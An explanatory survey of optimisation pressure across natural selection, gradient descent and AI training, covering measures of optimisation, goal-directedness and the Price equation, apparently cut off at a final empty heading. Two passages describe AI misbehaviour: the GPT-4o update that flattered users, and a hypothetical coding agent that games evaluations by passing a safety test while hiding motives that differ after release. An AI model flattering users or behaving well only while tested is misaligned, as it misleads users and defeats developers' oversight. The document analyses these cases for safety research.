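# Theories of optimisation pressure in evolved and trained systems

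## What is optimisation pressure, and where does it act?

Optimisation pressure is the degree to which a process favours some outcomes over others by a criterion, compared with what would happen without that process. Hunger and scarce prey exert it on the legs of wolves, a pigeon breeder on the next brood, and an engineer training a neural network on the numbers inside the network. Modern AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, not from developers writing it line by line, so anyone who wants to predict what such a system will do has reason to ask what its training favoured, and how strongly.

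The general question is older than AI. Evolutionary biologists have a mathematical theory of how traits spread, and decision theorists have one of how a rational agent chooses. A much smaller group of researchers, in a field called agent foundations, studies what an agent is.

### Basic concepts

An objective is anything that ranks outcomes as better or worse. *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to optimisation by the independent researcher Alex Altair, treats it as an ordering of a system's possible states. In numerical work, people usually write it as a loss function, a formula that gives each candidate an error score, with lower scores better. Nobody has to have the objective in mind. In Altair's example, space probes land all over a foggy planet and then roll to the bottoms of its craters. "Lower is better" describes where they end up, even though the probes have no goals and nobody wrote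 down the rule.

Natural selection needs variation, meaning that the members of a population differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of a population of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more offspring, who inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads. In 1978 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals within a species differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. In the narrow sense, selection is that difference in the number of offspring, though many writers use the word for the whole cycle.

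Fitness measures how much a variant's share of the population grows. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes *q′* = *wq*, where *q* is the variant's current share, *q′* is its share after a round of selection and *w* is its relative fitness. If long-legged wolves make up 10% of one generation and 12% of the next, their relative fitness is 1.2, and that of the other wolves is 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98. These values describe how the shares changed but don't explain why.

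Pressure can also act without any visible change. Suppose each of two gene variants spreads whenever it is the rarer. The population settles at a stable mixture, and the pressure holds it there.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. These are usually set by gradient descent, in which a computer works out which small change in each weight would reduce the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats. For example, if a single weight *x* is 3 and the loss is (*x* − 5)², the slope is −4. A downhill step of one tenth of the slope moves the weight to 3.4 and cuts the loss from 4 to 2.56.

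In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The system's policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe an AI that picks up trash. If a circuit in its network makes grabbing more likely when trash is near, and grabbing then earns high reward, training strengthens the circuit, and the policy comes to include "grab trash when you see it".

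### The levels

A level is a place where a process of this kind acts. What varies, what persists and by what criterion together define it.

| Level | What varies | What persists | Criterion | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on genes | Gene variants in a population | Variants whose carriers leave more copies | Survival and reproduction | Generations: under an hour in some bacteria, decades in humans |
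| Learning within a lifetime | An animal's behaviour | Habits that paid off | Food, pain, approval and other signals in the brain | Seconds to years |
| Training of network weights | The network's outputs, and with them its weights | Weight changes that improve the score | Loss or reward | Seconds to minutes per update, up to months per run |
| Search inside a trained model | Candidate moves or plans | The candidate with the best score | The model's own estimate of quality | Fractions of a second to hours |
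| Developers' choice of models | Whole models and training recipes | Models that reach release, recipes that developers reuse | Test results, user trials, human judgement | Days to months |
| Competition and copying after release | Rival models, stored memories, prompts | Whatever people and other systems keep using or copying | Continued use | Minutes for a stored note, months for a market |

Some researchers see several of these rows as one process, although the rows differ in important ways. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-General Evolutionary Process*, treat the selection of behaviour within a lifetime as the same kind of process as selection across generations. Frank describes both natural selection and gradient descent with a single equation.

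An ordinary training run, for instance, makes many small changes to one network rather than selecting the best from a population, and what varies is mostly the network's attempts at its tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a run of reinforcement learning on code repair. For every update, the developers drew 16 attempts at each of 128 problems, or 2,048 attempts, and training typically converged within 40 to 50 updates. This training, roughly 80,000 to 100,000 attempts in all, raised the model's success rate on a standard set of software problems from 41.9% to 44.3% in one test set-up. When every attempt at a problem fails, the process has little to favour, and the developers ignored any problem on which no attempt scored above 0.5 because such problems made training less stable and less effective.

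Search inside a model is easiest to see in a chess program. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes how such a program considers a great many moves, evaluates each, and then plays one. Its programmers designed it to search. It is harder to say whether training can produce an inner optimiser, which is a system that searches in this way to pursue an objective that the system itself represents, without anyone having designed it to.

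Levels of optimisation also nest. Evolution produced brains that learn, and engineers train networks in simulated physics to control real robots. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a common arrangement in which a slow, wasteful outer criterion that is hard to fool, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and constrains a fast inner one that may be misguided. For example, a firm can plan badly for a while before it goes bankrupt.

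AI companies fit this picture less well, because their outer check is often also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it far too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, changes to training had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and user feedback probably made the shift worse. Yet the company's offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI went ahead because of those results and withdrew the update after three days. Training and testing both relied on users' first impressions, so testing did little to correct the training.

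The bottom row of the table has the least evidence. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a memory store that every running copy of a model can read and write. Notes that shape behaviour, and that copies keep passing on, would then spread much as ideas spread among people. They call current discussion of this quite speculative. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) expects such processes to explain much of what AIs want once AIs stay coherent for long enough, and adds that at the time of writing AIs tended to lose coherence over very long stretches of work.

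### A coding agent under several pressures

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished a task. Mallen and Shlegeris use a simplified one as their worked example. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on a sequence of programming episodes, and in each episode

reward = number of test cases passed + reward model's score.

A test case checks whether the code does the right thing on a particular input. A reward model is a second network whose output serves as a grade. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes its best-known use, in which developers train it to reflect human preferences. The two parts of the reward can disagree, since some test cases may be wrong and code can score well with the reward model without being good.

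Real training looks much like this. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *CodeLift* that the standard recipe rewards the agent only if its code passes every test. Counting the tests passed gives a finer signal, but they found it an unreliable guide to quality, since one feature may have a single hard test and another a hundred trivial ones.

In *SWE-RM*, which comes closer to the example, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict, from the full record of an agent's work, whether the agent had resolved the problem. The model gives each attempt a score *s* from 0 to 1. When they trained the agent, an attempt that resolved the problem earned 1 + *s*, an unfinished attempt −0.5 + *s*, and any other attempt *s*. With this combined reward, the agent solved 54.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 51.8% when they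 trained it on test results alone.

Optimisation pressure acts on such an agent at most of the levels in the table. Gradient updates change its weights after each batch of episodes. During a task, it may draft several repairs and pursue the one it predicts will work. Its developers compare versions on held-out evaluations and release one. After release, customers choose between it and its rivals. If its copies share a memory, they will reread some notes and neglect others. Genes and lifetime learning affect it only through the people whose judgements the developers collect.

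### What each theory takes as given

Evolutionary biologists start from a population whose members vary and reproduce, and ask which variants will spread, without assuming that the members want anything. Decision theorists start from an agent that already has preferences over options, and ask what would make those preferences rational. The orthodox answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own assessment. The theory does not address where the agent and its values came from. Researchers in agent foundations ask a more basic question, which is what makes a physical system an agent at all. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* includes the problem of determining whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded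 Agency*, explain why the usual models of rational choice do not settle this. Those models place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, whereas a real agent is inside the world, is smaller than it, and consists of parts that can work against each other.

Because the field starts from such basic questions, it has little to test its ideas against. In *Agent foundations*, Altair says that its methods are almost exclusively mathematical and that its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. A reply to the essay objects that humans and existing AI models could both serve as test cases, and that we have no reason to trust a theory about more powerful systems if it tells us nothing about either. It seems fair to expect any of the three theories, when someone applies it to AI, to tell us something about humans or existing models.

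### Why the level matters for safety

A prediction that holds at one level can be false at another. For example, some genes bias the production of eggs or sperm in their own favour. Such a gene can spread without helping the animal that carries it reproduce, so we would fail to predict its spread if we considered only what is good for the animal.

Shum and colleagues found that two of their early reward models were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts, improving results by 4.7% and 4.5%. But when used as the reward in training, one produced steady improvement and the other made the run unstable until it collapsed. Picking the best attempt only requires ranking a good one first, while training uses the scores of all the attempts, and the scores from the model whose run collapsed often failed to separate good attempts from bad ones.

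When several agents interact, whether a system counts as aligned can depend on the level at which it is described. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that feedback loops among agents, people and their surroundings can make the whole system behave in fundamentally different ways from its parts. *A phylogeny of agents* considers a fully automated firm, which an analyst might describe as a market of ideas and goods or as a single utility maximiser, and holds that the firm can count as aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

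If reward alone decides which motivations survive in the coding agent, an agent that cares only about reward does as well as any other. But suppose developers also test the agent with a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the reward-seeking agent will accept, and that the developers will then try to remove the tendency before release. An agent that wants above all to be released would refuse the offer and pass. The test therefore changes which motivations do best, but it favours the intended ones only if the developers can distinguish them from a good imitation. Training scores cannot reveal the difference because, as Mallen stresses, agents with quite different motives can behave identically in training and differently only after release.

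## How can optimisation be defined and measured?

Measuring optimisation pressure requires specifying which outcomes were possible, how the criterion ranks them, and what would have happened without the process. The last requirement causes most of the difficulty. Researchers have proposed several measures, which can give different values for the same event.

### Bits of optimisation

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and counts those at least as good as the one reached. Then

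optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

A process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target containing 2/8 of them, which takes 2 bits of optimisation. Reaching the top 1/1,024 takes 10 bits, and each further bit halves the target. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the target is tiny. Yudkowsky points out that it would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

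If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, probabilities replace the count. The score is then −log₂ of the probability of doing at least this well without optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore reads a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. An early commenter on the essay objected that this is the same mistake people make with p-values. If we know that any optimiser in the area would have scored at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

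The ordering also needs a justification, because we could invent an ordering to fit any outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin flips represents 30 bits of optimisation if we suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that supposing such a preference is justified only if it shortens our description of events. Here it doesn't, because we could only state the preference by writing out the whole sequence.

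### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by how a system moves rather than by how unlikely its end state is. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds √2. It minimises (*x*² − 2)² by gradient descent, starting from a guess of 1, and the guesses settle at 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still returns to √2, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin around √2 does not include every value. Overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to −√2, and overwriting it with 0, where the slope is zero, leaves it stuck at 0.

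A ball in a valley is an optimising system too, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, even after a push. A set of moving billiard balls is not, because shifting one would probably change where they all come to rest. A tree is an optimising system because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and carries on after losing leaves, a branch or even its trunk.

Flint compares such systems in three respects:

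- **Robustness:** how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- **Duality:** how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it acts on.
- **Retargetability:** whether a tiny change can give the system a different target and leave it just as effective.

Suppose a ball is rolling into a valley and we add a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The system becomes more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier, and the robot is clearly separate from the ball. But one flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable it, and one reversed sign in its code might make it carry the ball uphill. No change that small would redirect a ball rolling on its own. A tree has no separate part that does the optimising, and to change the shape of its leaves we would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once. A language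 model that follows instructions is about as retargetable as a system can be, since one sentence in the prompt changes its target.

### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's measure needs a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that this means different things for different kinds of optimiser.

Demski distinguishes two kinds of optimisation, selection and control. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, is an example of selection. It builds and scores many candidates, such as settings of a network's weights, one after another, and then outputs one. It can build any candidate, trying one has no effect on how good the others are, and only the final output counts. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It has only one flight, and it steers by what its sensors detect. Each turn affects which turns are still possible, and the missile cannot go back to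 try another path.

We can measure selection fairly objectively, because we can inspect the candidates and their scores and compare the output with a candidate picked at random. A controller such as a guided missile flies only one path, so to say that it hit a small target, we have to decide which other paths it might have flown and how likely each was. For example, we could compare it with a missile whose fins are locked or with one whose fins move at random. A controller also need not contain any representation of its goal, so we may have to infer the goal as well.

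A chess program is both a selector and a controller. During a game it is a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by running a selection process over possible continuations. If it plays the move it rates highest out of 32 legal ones, it scores 5 bits as a selector by its own evaluation, even if the move is bad. As a controller it is scored on winning, and the score depends on the baseline. A win counts as about 20 bits if the baseline is a program that moves at random and would beat this opponent once in a million games, but as 1 bit if the baseline is a player who would win half the time.

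Some cases are hard to classify as selection or control. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds can try any machine at any time, which looks like selection, but must accept the result of every try, so Demski counts this case as control. Demski remains unsure whether the two terms distinguish kinds of object or only ways of analysing them. The distinction matters because one influential definition of an optimiser covers only systems that search internally, which excludes thermostats and plants.

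### The best of 1,000 samples

We can measure selection exactly in one common case, called best-of-*n* sampling. A developer draws *n* answers from a language model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose that *n* = 1,000 and that the model has a vast number of possible answers, each improbable and no two with the same score.

One way to measure the result is by rank. On average, the best of *n* random draws lies at the top 1/(*n* + 1) of everything the model might have produced, which is the top 1/1,001 for the 1,000 draws here. Yudkowsky's formula gives −log₂(1/1,001), or about 10 bits.

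The other way is to compare the distribution of answers before and after. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the answers that the new procedure gives, works out how many times likelier each one has become, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-*n* it comes to

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With *n* = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 8.5 bits.

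Drawing evenly from exactly the top 1/1,001 of answers would give a divergence of about 10 bits. Best-of-1,000 has no sharp cut-off. It makes the very best answers 1,000 times as likely as they were, but an answer a thousandth of the way down the ranking only about 368 times as likely. In 37% of cases its pick comes from below that point, where the ratio is smaller still. Averaged over all picks, the divergence is about 1.4 bits lower than it would be with the sharp cut-off.

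Even the rank figure depends on how we average. If we calculate the bits for each pick and then take the mean, best-of-1,000 scores 10.8 bits, and a single random draw already scores 1.4. The divergence also depends on its direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists bounds for several alternatives, including *n* − 1 − ln *n*, or about 992 nats, for averaging over the original model's answers instead of the new ones. This bound is large because best-of-1,000 almost never gives most of the original model's answers.

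Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the *n* answers are unlikely to include repeats. For a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the divergence cannot exceed 1 bit however many samples we draw, but the formula grows without limit. The rank measure also gives 1 bit here, since half of the model's output is as good as the best.

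None of these figures includes effort. Going from 1,000 samples to 2,000 adds about 1 bit by either method but takes twice the effort, while a cleverer procedure might reach 10 bits in one attempt. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Another suggested distinguishing power, which we can see in the results, from effort or pressure, which depends on how the searcher works.

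### Hard cases

The researcher Daniel Filan raised the bottle cap as a problem for definitions like Yudkowsky's. Water in a capped bottle occupies a tiny share of its possible arrangements, so if somebody prefers it there, the cap seems to exert many bits of optimisation. Flint's definition can exclude the cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

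Filan also asked whether a human liver is an optimiser of its owner's bank balance, since the owner could not earn money without it. Flint replied that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that asking which organ does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This reply is less helpful for AI, where developers often need to know whether the model, the software around it or the user is steering. Duality gives an answer to that question only when the parts separate cleanly.

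Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is not an optimiser of entropy, or is at most an extremely weak one, even though closed systems drift towards disorder. Disordered configurations make up nearly all possible configurations, so the target is almost as large as its basin, and reaching it counts as close to 0 bits of optimisation. Trees and computers eventually decay, so they do not stay at their targets forever. To account for this, Flint suggests setting a time limit or assuming an outside power supply.

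Choosing the baseline is harder. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a reader imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. We could instead take the existence of the buttons as given and set the baseline as someone pressing one at random, in which case pressing the better button scores 1 bit. That seems right, but the result then depends entirely on the choice of baseline, and the same reader argues that finding the correct default is essentially the whole problem.

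Another reader worried that someone who fully understood a machine would never be surprised by it, and so could never call it an optimiser. Altair replied that the measure concerns how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present, and learning how the machine works does not change that. The score still depends on someone's estimate of what would have happened without the machine, unless they can run the experiment both ways.

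### Using the strength of preferences

The number of bits depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. The second-best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that uses utilities, which are numbers for how much better one outcome is than another. Utility scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so the measure should not change if we double every utility or add 5 to each one.

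One candidate measure is the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, with utility measured relative to the worst outcome. Rescaling utility does not change the score. But the worst outcome affects every score, even if it has zero probability.

Another candidate builds on work by John Wentworth, who converts utilities into a probability distribution. In the base-2 version, each extra unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcomes with a code designed for that distribution. The drawback is that each bit is just a unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the score. Later in 2023 the same project stated its requirements formally and showed that no measure can meet them all.

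Altair doubts that much is lost by describing optimisation with an ordering instead of utilities. An agent needs utilities to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good result and a 60% chance of a better one. Gradient descent and natural selection do not weigh gambles, so Altair thinks an ordering is enough to describe what they do.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Several groups have since tried to measure a narrower property, how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, count a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict what it does by assuming it optimises some utility function. In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They model a mouse that wants cheese, assume as little else as possible, and adjust one parameter,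 for how reliably the mouse gets what it wants, until the predictions fit best. The model gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for pure guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always runs away from it. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score.

The researchers tested the measure on simulated agents in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The more randomly an agent acted, the closer its score came to zero. Enlarging the goal area lowered the score of an agent that played perfectly, because more ways of behaving now did well, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when the method searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, because the agent was heading for the nearest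 goal squares and a narrower goal described this better.

As with the coin sequence, we can always invent a goal that fits an agent's behaviour. Any agent that acts predictably is maximally directed at performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. For example, it is unclear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If two mice compete while watching each other, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score only measures how well a chosen model fits the system. That seems correct, though such scores can still be useful for comparing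 systems under the same model.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, sought a measure that is easier to compute. They treat a policy as more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from optimising a sparse reward, which is given in only a few situations and so should require planning to obtain. They trained classifiers to recognise such policies, first in 10,000 small random environments and later in the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of the model on maths problems, applying the training signal to one random token (a word or piece of a word) per answer, to ten tokens, or to all of them. A classifier trained on one set of problems correctly ranked the copies by sparsity on another set. This suggests that a classifier can detect sparse training, but the experiment did not test whether such training makes a language model more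 goal-directed.

A clumsy agent can also try hard and fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would let it achieve:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Researchers gave eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a simulated set of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that it could repeat as often as it liked. The researchers had already recorded how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, and they used this to simulate the towers it could have built. The score was the real towers' average gain in height over random towers, divided by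 the simulated towers' gain. If random towers averaged 14 cm, simulated towers 18 cm and real towers 17 cm, the score would be 3/4, or 0.75.

Most models scored below 1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close enough that it is unclear whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is the best evidence that the score reflects something about the model itself. However, the models tested date from early 2025. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt, so it could miss how well a model pursues a goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

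*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated grid mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance, so it was probably not relying on quirks of the layout. However, a key distracted it even when there was no door to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

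The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a coarse map with approximate positions for the model and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Some moves that look aimless on the real maze may therefore be reasonable on the coarse map, and a score based only on behaviour would count them as a lack of direction.

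## Do natural selection and gradient descent follow the same mathematics?

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve something in small steps. An equation from evolutionary biology, named after the geneticist George Price, can describe a step of either. This does not imply that the two processes build similar things.

### The Price equation

Suppose that variant *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of a population and has a trait value *θ*ᵢ, such as leg length. The population's mean trait *θ̄* is the sum of *q*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ over all variants. After a round of selection the variant's share is *q*ᵢ′ = *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is its relative fitness. Its offspring have the trait value *θ*ᵢ + Δ*θ*ᵢ, since they may not exactly resemble their parents. The change in the mean is therefore

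Δ*θ̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ′(*θ*ᵢ + Δ*θ*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ*θ*ᵢ = Σ (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*θ*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ′Δ*θ*ᵢ.

Now replace *q*ᵢ′ with *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. The first sum becomes Σ *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − 1)*θ*ᵢ. Because relative fitness averages 1, this is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when variants with more of the trait grow faster. The second sum is the average change between parent and offspring, weighted by fitness. This gives the Price equation:

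Δ*θ̄* = Cov(*w*, *θ*) + E(*w*Δ*θ*).

For example, suppose half the population has trait value 0 and relative fitness 0.8, and the other half has trait value 1 and relative fitness 1.2. After one round of selection, the shares are 40% and 60%, so the mean trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This rise of 0.1 equals the covariance between fitness and trait value. If the second group's offspring lose 0.1 of the trait value in transmission, the second term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the net rise is 0.04.

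The derivation doesn't depend on biology or on why the shares changed. If a flood happened to drown more of the first type, its relative fitness would still be 0.8. Biologists can also apply the equation a second time, to groups within a population.

### Force, metric, bias and noise

Frank rewrites the equation so that it looks like a rule for training a neural network. If *f* is the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a plot of fitness against the trait, the covariance equals *f* times the variance of the trait. In the example, going from trait 0 to trait 1 raises fitness by 0.4 and the variance is 0.25, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Gradient ascent (gradient descent run uphill) takes the same step when the slope is 0.4 and the learning rate, the number that multiplies the slope, is 0.25.

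Frank calls the slope the force. The variance is the metric, because it sets how far a given force moves the mean. The second term of the Price equation becomes the bias, and a final term adds random noise:

Δ*θ̄* = **Mf** + **b** + **ξ**.

In the example with imperfect transmission, the bias is −0.06. Of this, −0.05 is the average loss across the parents, which would occur even without selection. The other −0.01 arises because the type that loses some of its trait is also growing.

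With several traits, **f** is a list of slopes and **M** is a table of variances and covariances. For example, leg length and body weight in wolves might each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between them. If fitness rises by 0.2 per unit of leg length and weight has no effect of its own, mean leg length rises by 0.2 and mean weight by 0.1, because long-legged wolves tend to be heavy. A trait that does not vary cannot respond, however steep the slope.

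A neural network is usually trained without a population of variants. Frank handles this case by letting the variants cluster ever more tightly. The slope of the fitted line then becomes the ordinary gradient, but the variance shrinks to zero, so the metric must come from elsewhere. In machine learning, the programmer chooses it. With loss (*x* − 5)² and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moved the weight from 3 to 3.4. Newton's method instead divides the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Here the slope is −4 and the curvature is 2, so the weight moves by 2 and reaches the minimum at 5 in one step.

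| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness on traits | Variances and covariances of traits | Changes in transmission | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| Newton's method | Gradient | Inverse of the curvature | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient | Learning rate | None | Random choice of training examples |
| Adam | Gradient | Learning rate, scaled separately for each weight | Momentum | Random choice of training examples |

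Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of the data at each step. Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, also keeps two running averages for each weight. The average of recent gradients supplies momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the same direction. The average of recent squared gradients shortens the steps of weights whose gradients are large or noisy. Frank's scheme also covers Bayesian updating, in which a learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the data. The relative likelihood of the data takes the place of relative fitness.

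Selection changes its own metric, the variance, whereas a learning rate falls only if the engineer lowers it. In the example, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.24 after one round. It would be 0.09 once the fitter type made up 90% of the population and zero at 100%, when the mean would stop rising until mutation supplied new variation.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the shared form to simple algebra. When a quantity is the product *bx*, its change is *b*Δ*x* + *x*′Δ*b*, where *x*′ is the new value of *x*. This rule gives the Price equation when applied to shares and traits, and Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection when applied to gene frequencies and each gene's average effect on fitness. According to Fisher's theorem, the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changing gene frequencies, with the genes' average effects held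 fixed, equals the variance in fitness due to those effects. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in a neural network, also uses the chain rule, tracing an error in the output back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed.

Such a split does not identify causes by itself. In the example, we credited selection with +0.10 and transmission with −0.06. If we instead suppose that the transmission loss comes first, it accounts for −0.05, and selection between traits of 0 and 0.9 accounts for +0.09. Both versions add up to 0.04. As Frank explains, the terms have a causal meaning only when someone chooses what to hold fixed in the comparison.

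### When selection takes gradient steps

A stronger argument derives the step from a model of selection. In the model, an organism's genome is a list of numbers. The organism leaves two offspring, an exact copy and a slightly mutated one. One survives to be the next parent, and the fitter one is more likely to survive.

Suppose a mutation changes one of the numbers in a genome by +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, and fitness rises with a slope of 2. An upward mutant is 0.02 fitter than the unmutated copy. Under a logistic rule, a standard way to turn differences into probabilities, the upward mutant survives about 50.5% of the time and a downward mutant 49.5%. The average step is 0.5 × 0.01 × (0.505 − 0.495) = 0.00005. On a slope of 4 the average step doubles, because it is 0.000025 times the slope, just as in gradient ascent with that learning rate. In a direction where fitness is flat,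 mutations both ways survive equally often and cancel out, so with a longer genome the average step points along the gradient.

The result depends on six conditions, none of which is wholly true of living things.

| Condition | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome | When it also depends on rivals or surroundings, populations can cycle or settle into stable mixtures. This resembles training against copies of oneself more than ordinary training. |
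| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA comes in discrete letters, so there are differences in fitness between genomes but no true gradient. |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | The average step leans towards the changes that mutation produces most often. |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | Larger mutations respond to the curvature of the fitness function as well as its slope. |
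| The population has only one or two members | Several mutant lines can compete at once, and the population has no single position. |
| Organisms do not exchange genes | A mutation can spread separately from the genome in which it arose. |

The last two conditions can be dropped together if genes mix freely through a large population. Each small mutation then spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness, and the average movement again follows the gradient. This adds a new condition, that the population never splits into species. The model also omits learning within a lifetime, mate choice and genes that bias their own transmission.

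Even when every condition holds, only the average direction is sure to match. The noise in SGD comes from the data. If two weights each have an average gradient of zero, but every training example that pushes one up also pushes up the other, SGD will move them together, while the mutations in the model move them independently. The length of the step can differ too. If the fitter offspring always survived, the average step would be as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one, unlike in gradient descent.

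A match of this kind is also fairly easy to get. Over a small enough distance, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any procedure that tries small changes and favours improvements will follow it on average. Practical training also uses steps far too large for this small-step approximation to be exact.

One reply is that changing environments could also give natural selection correlated noise. Another is that Adam and momentum methods also alter the size and direction of the step, yet engineers still group them with gradient descent. The second reply is reasonable if the claim is only that natural selection belongs to a broad family of methods that climb slopes. But people keep inventing new methods in this family because they perform differently, and they can find solutions with different properties. The comparison therefore does little to help us predict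 which solution a training run will find.

### What the equation leaves open

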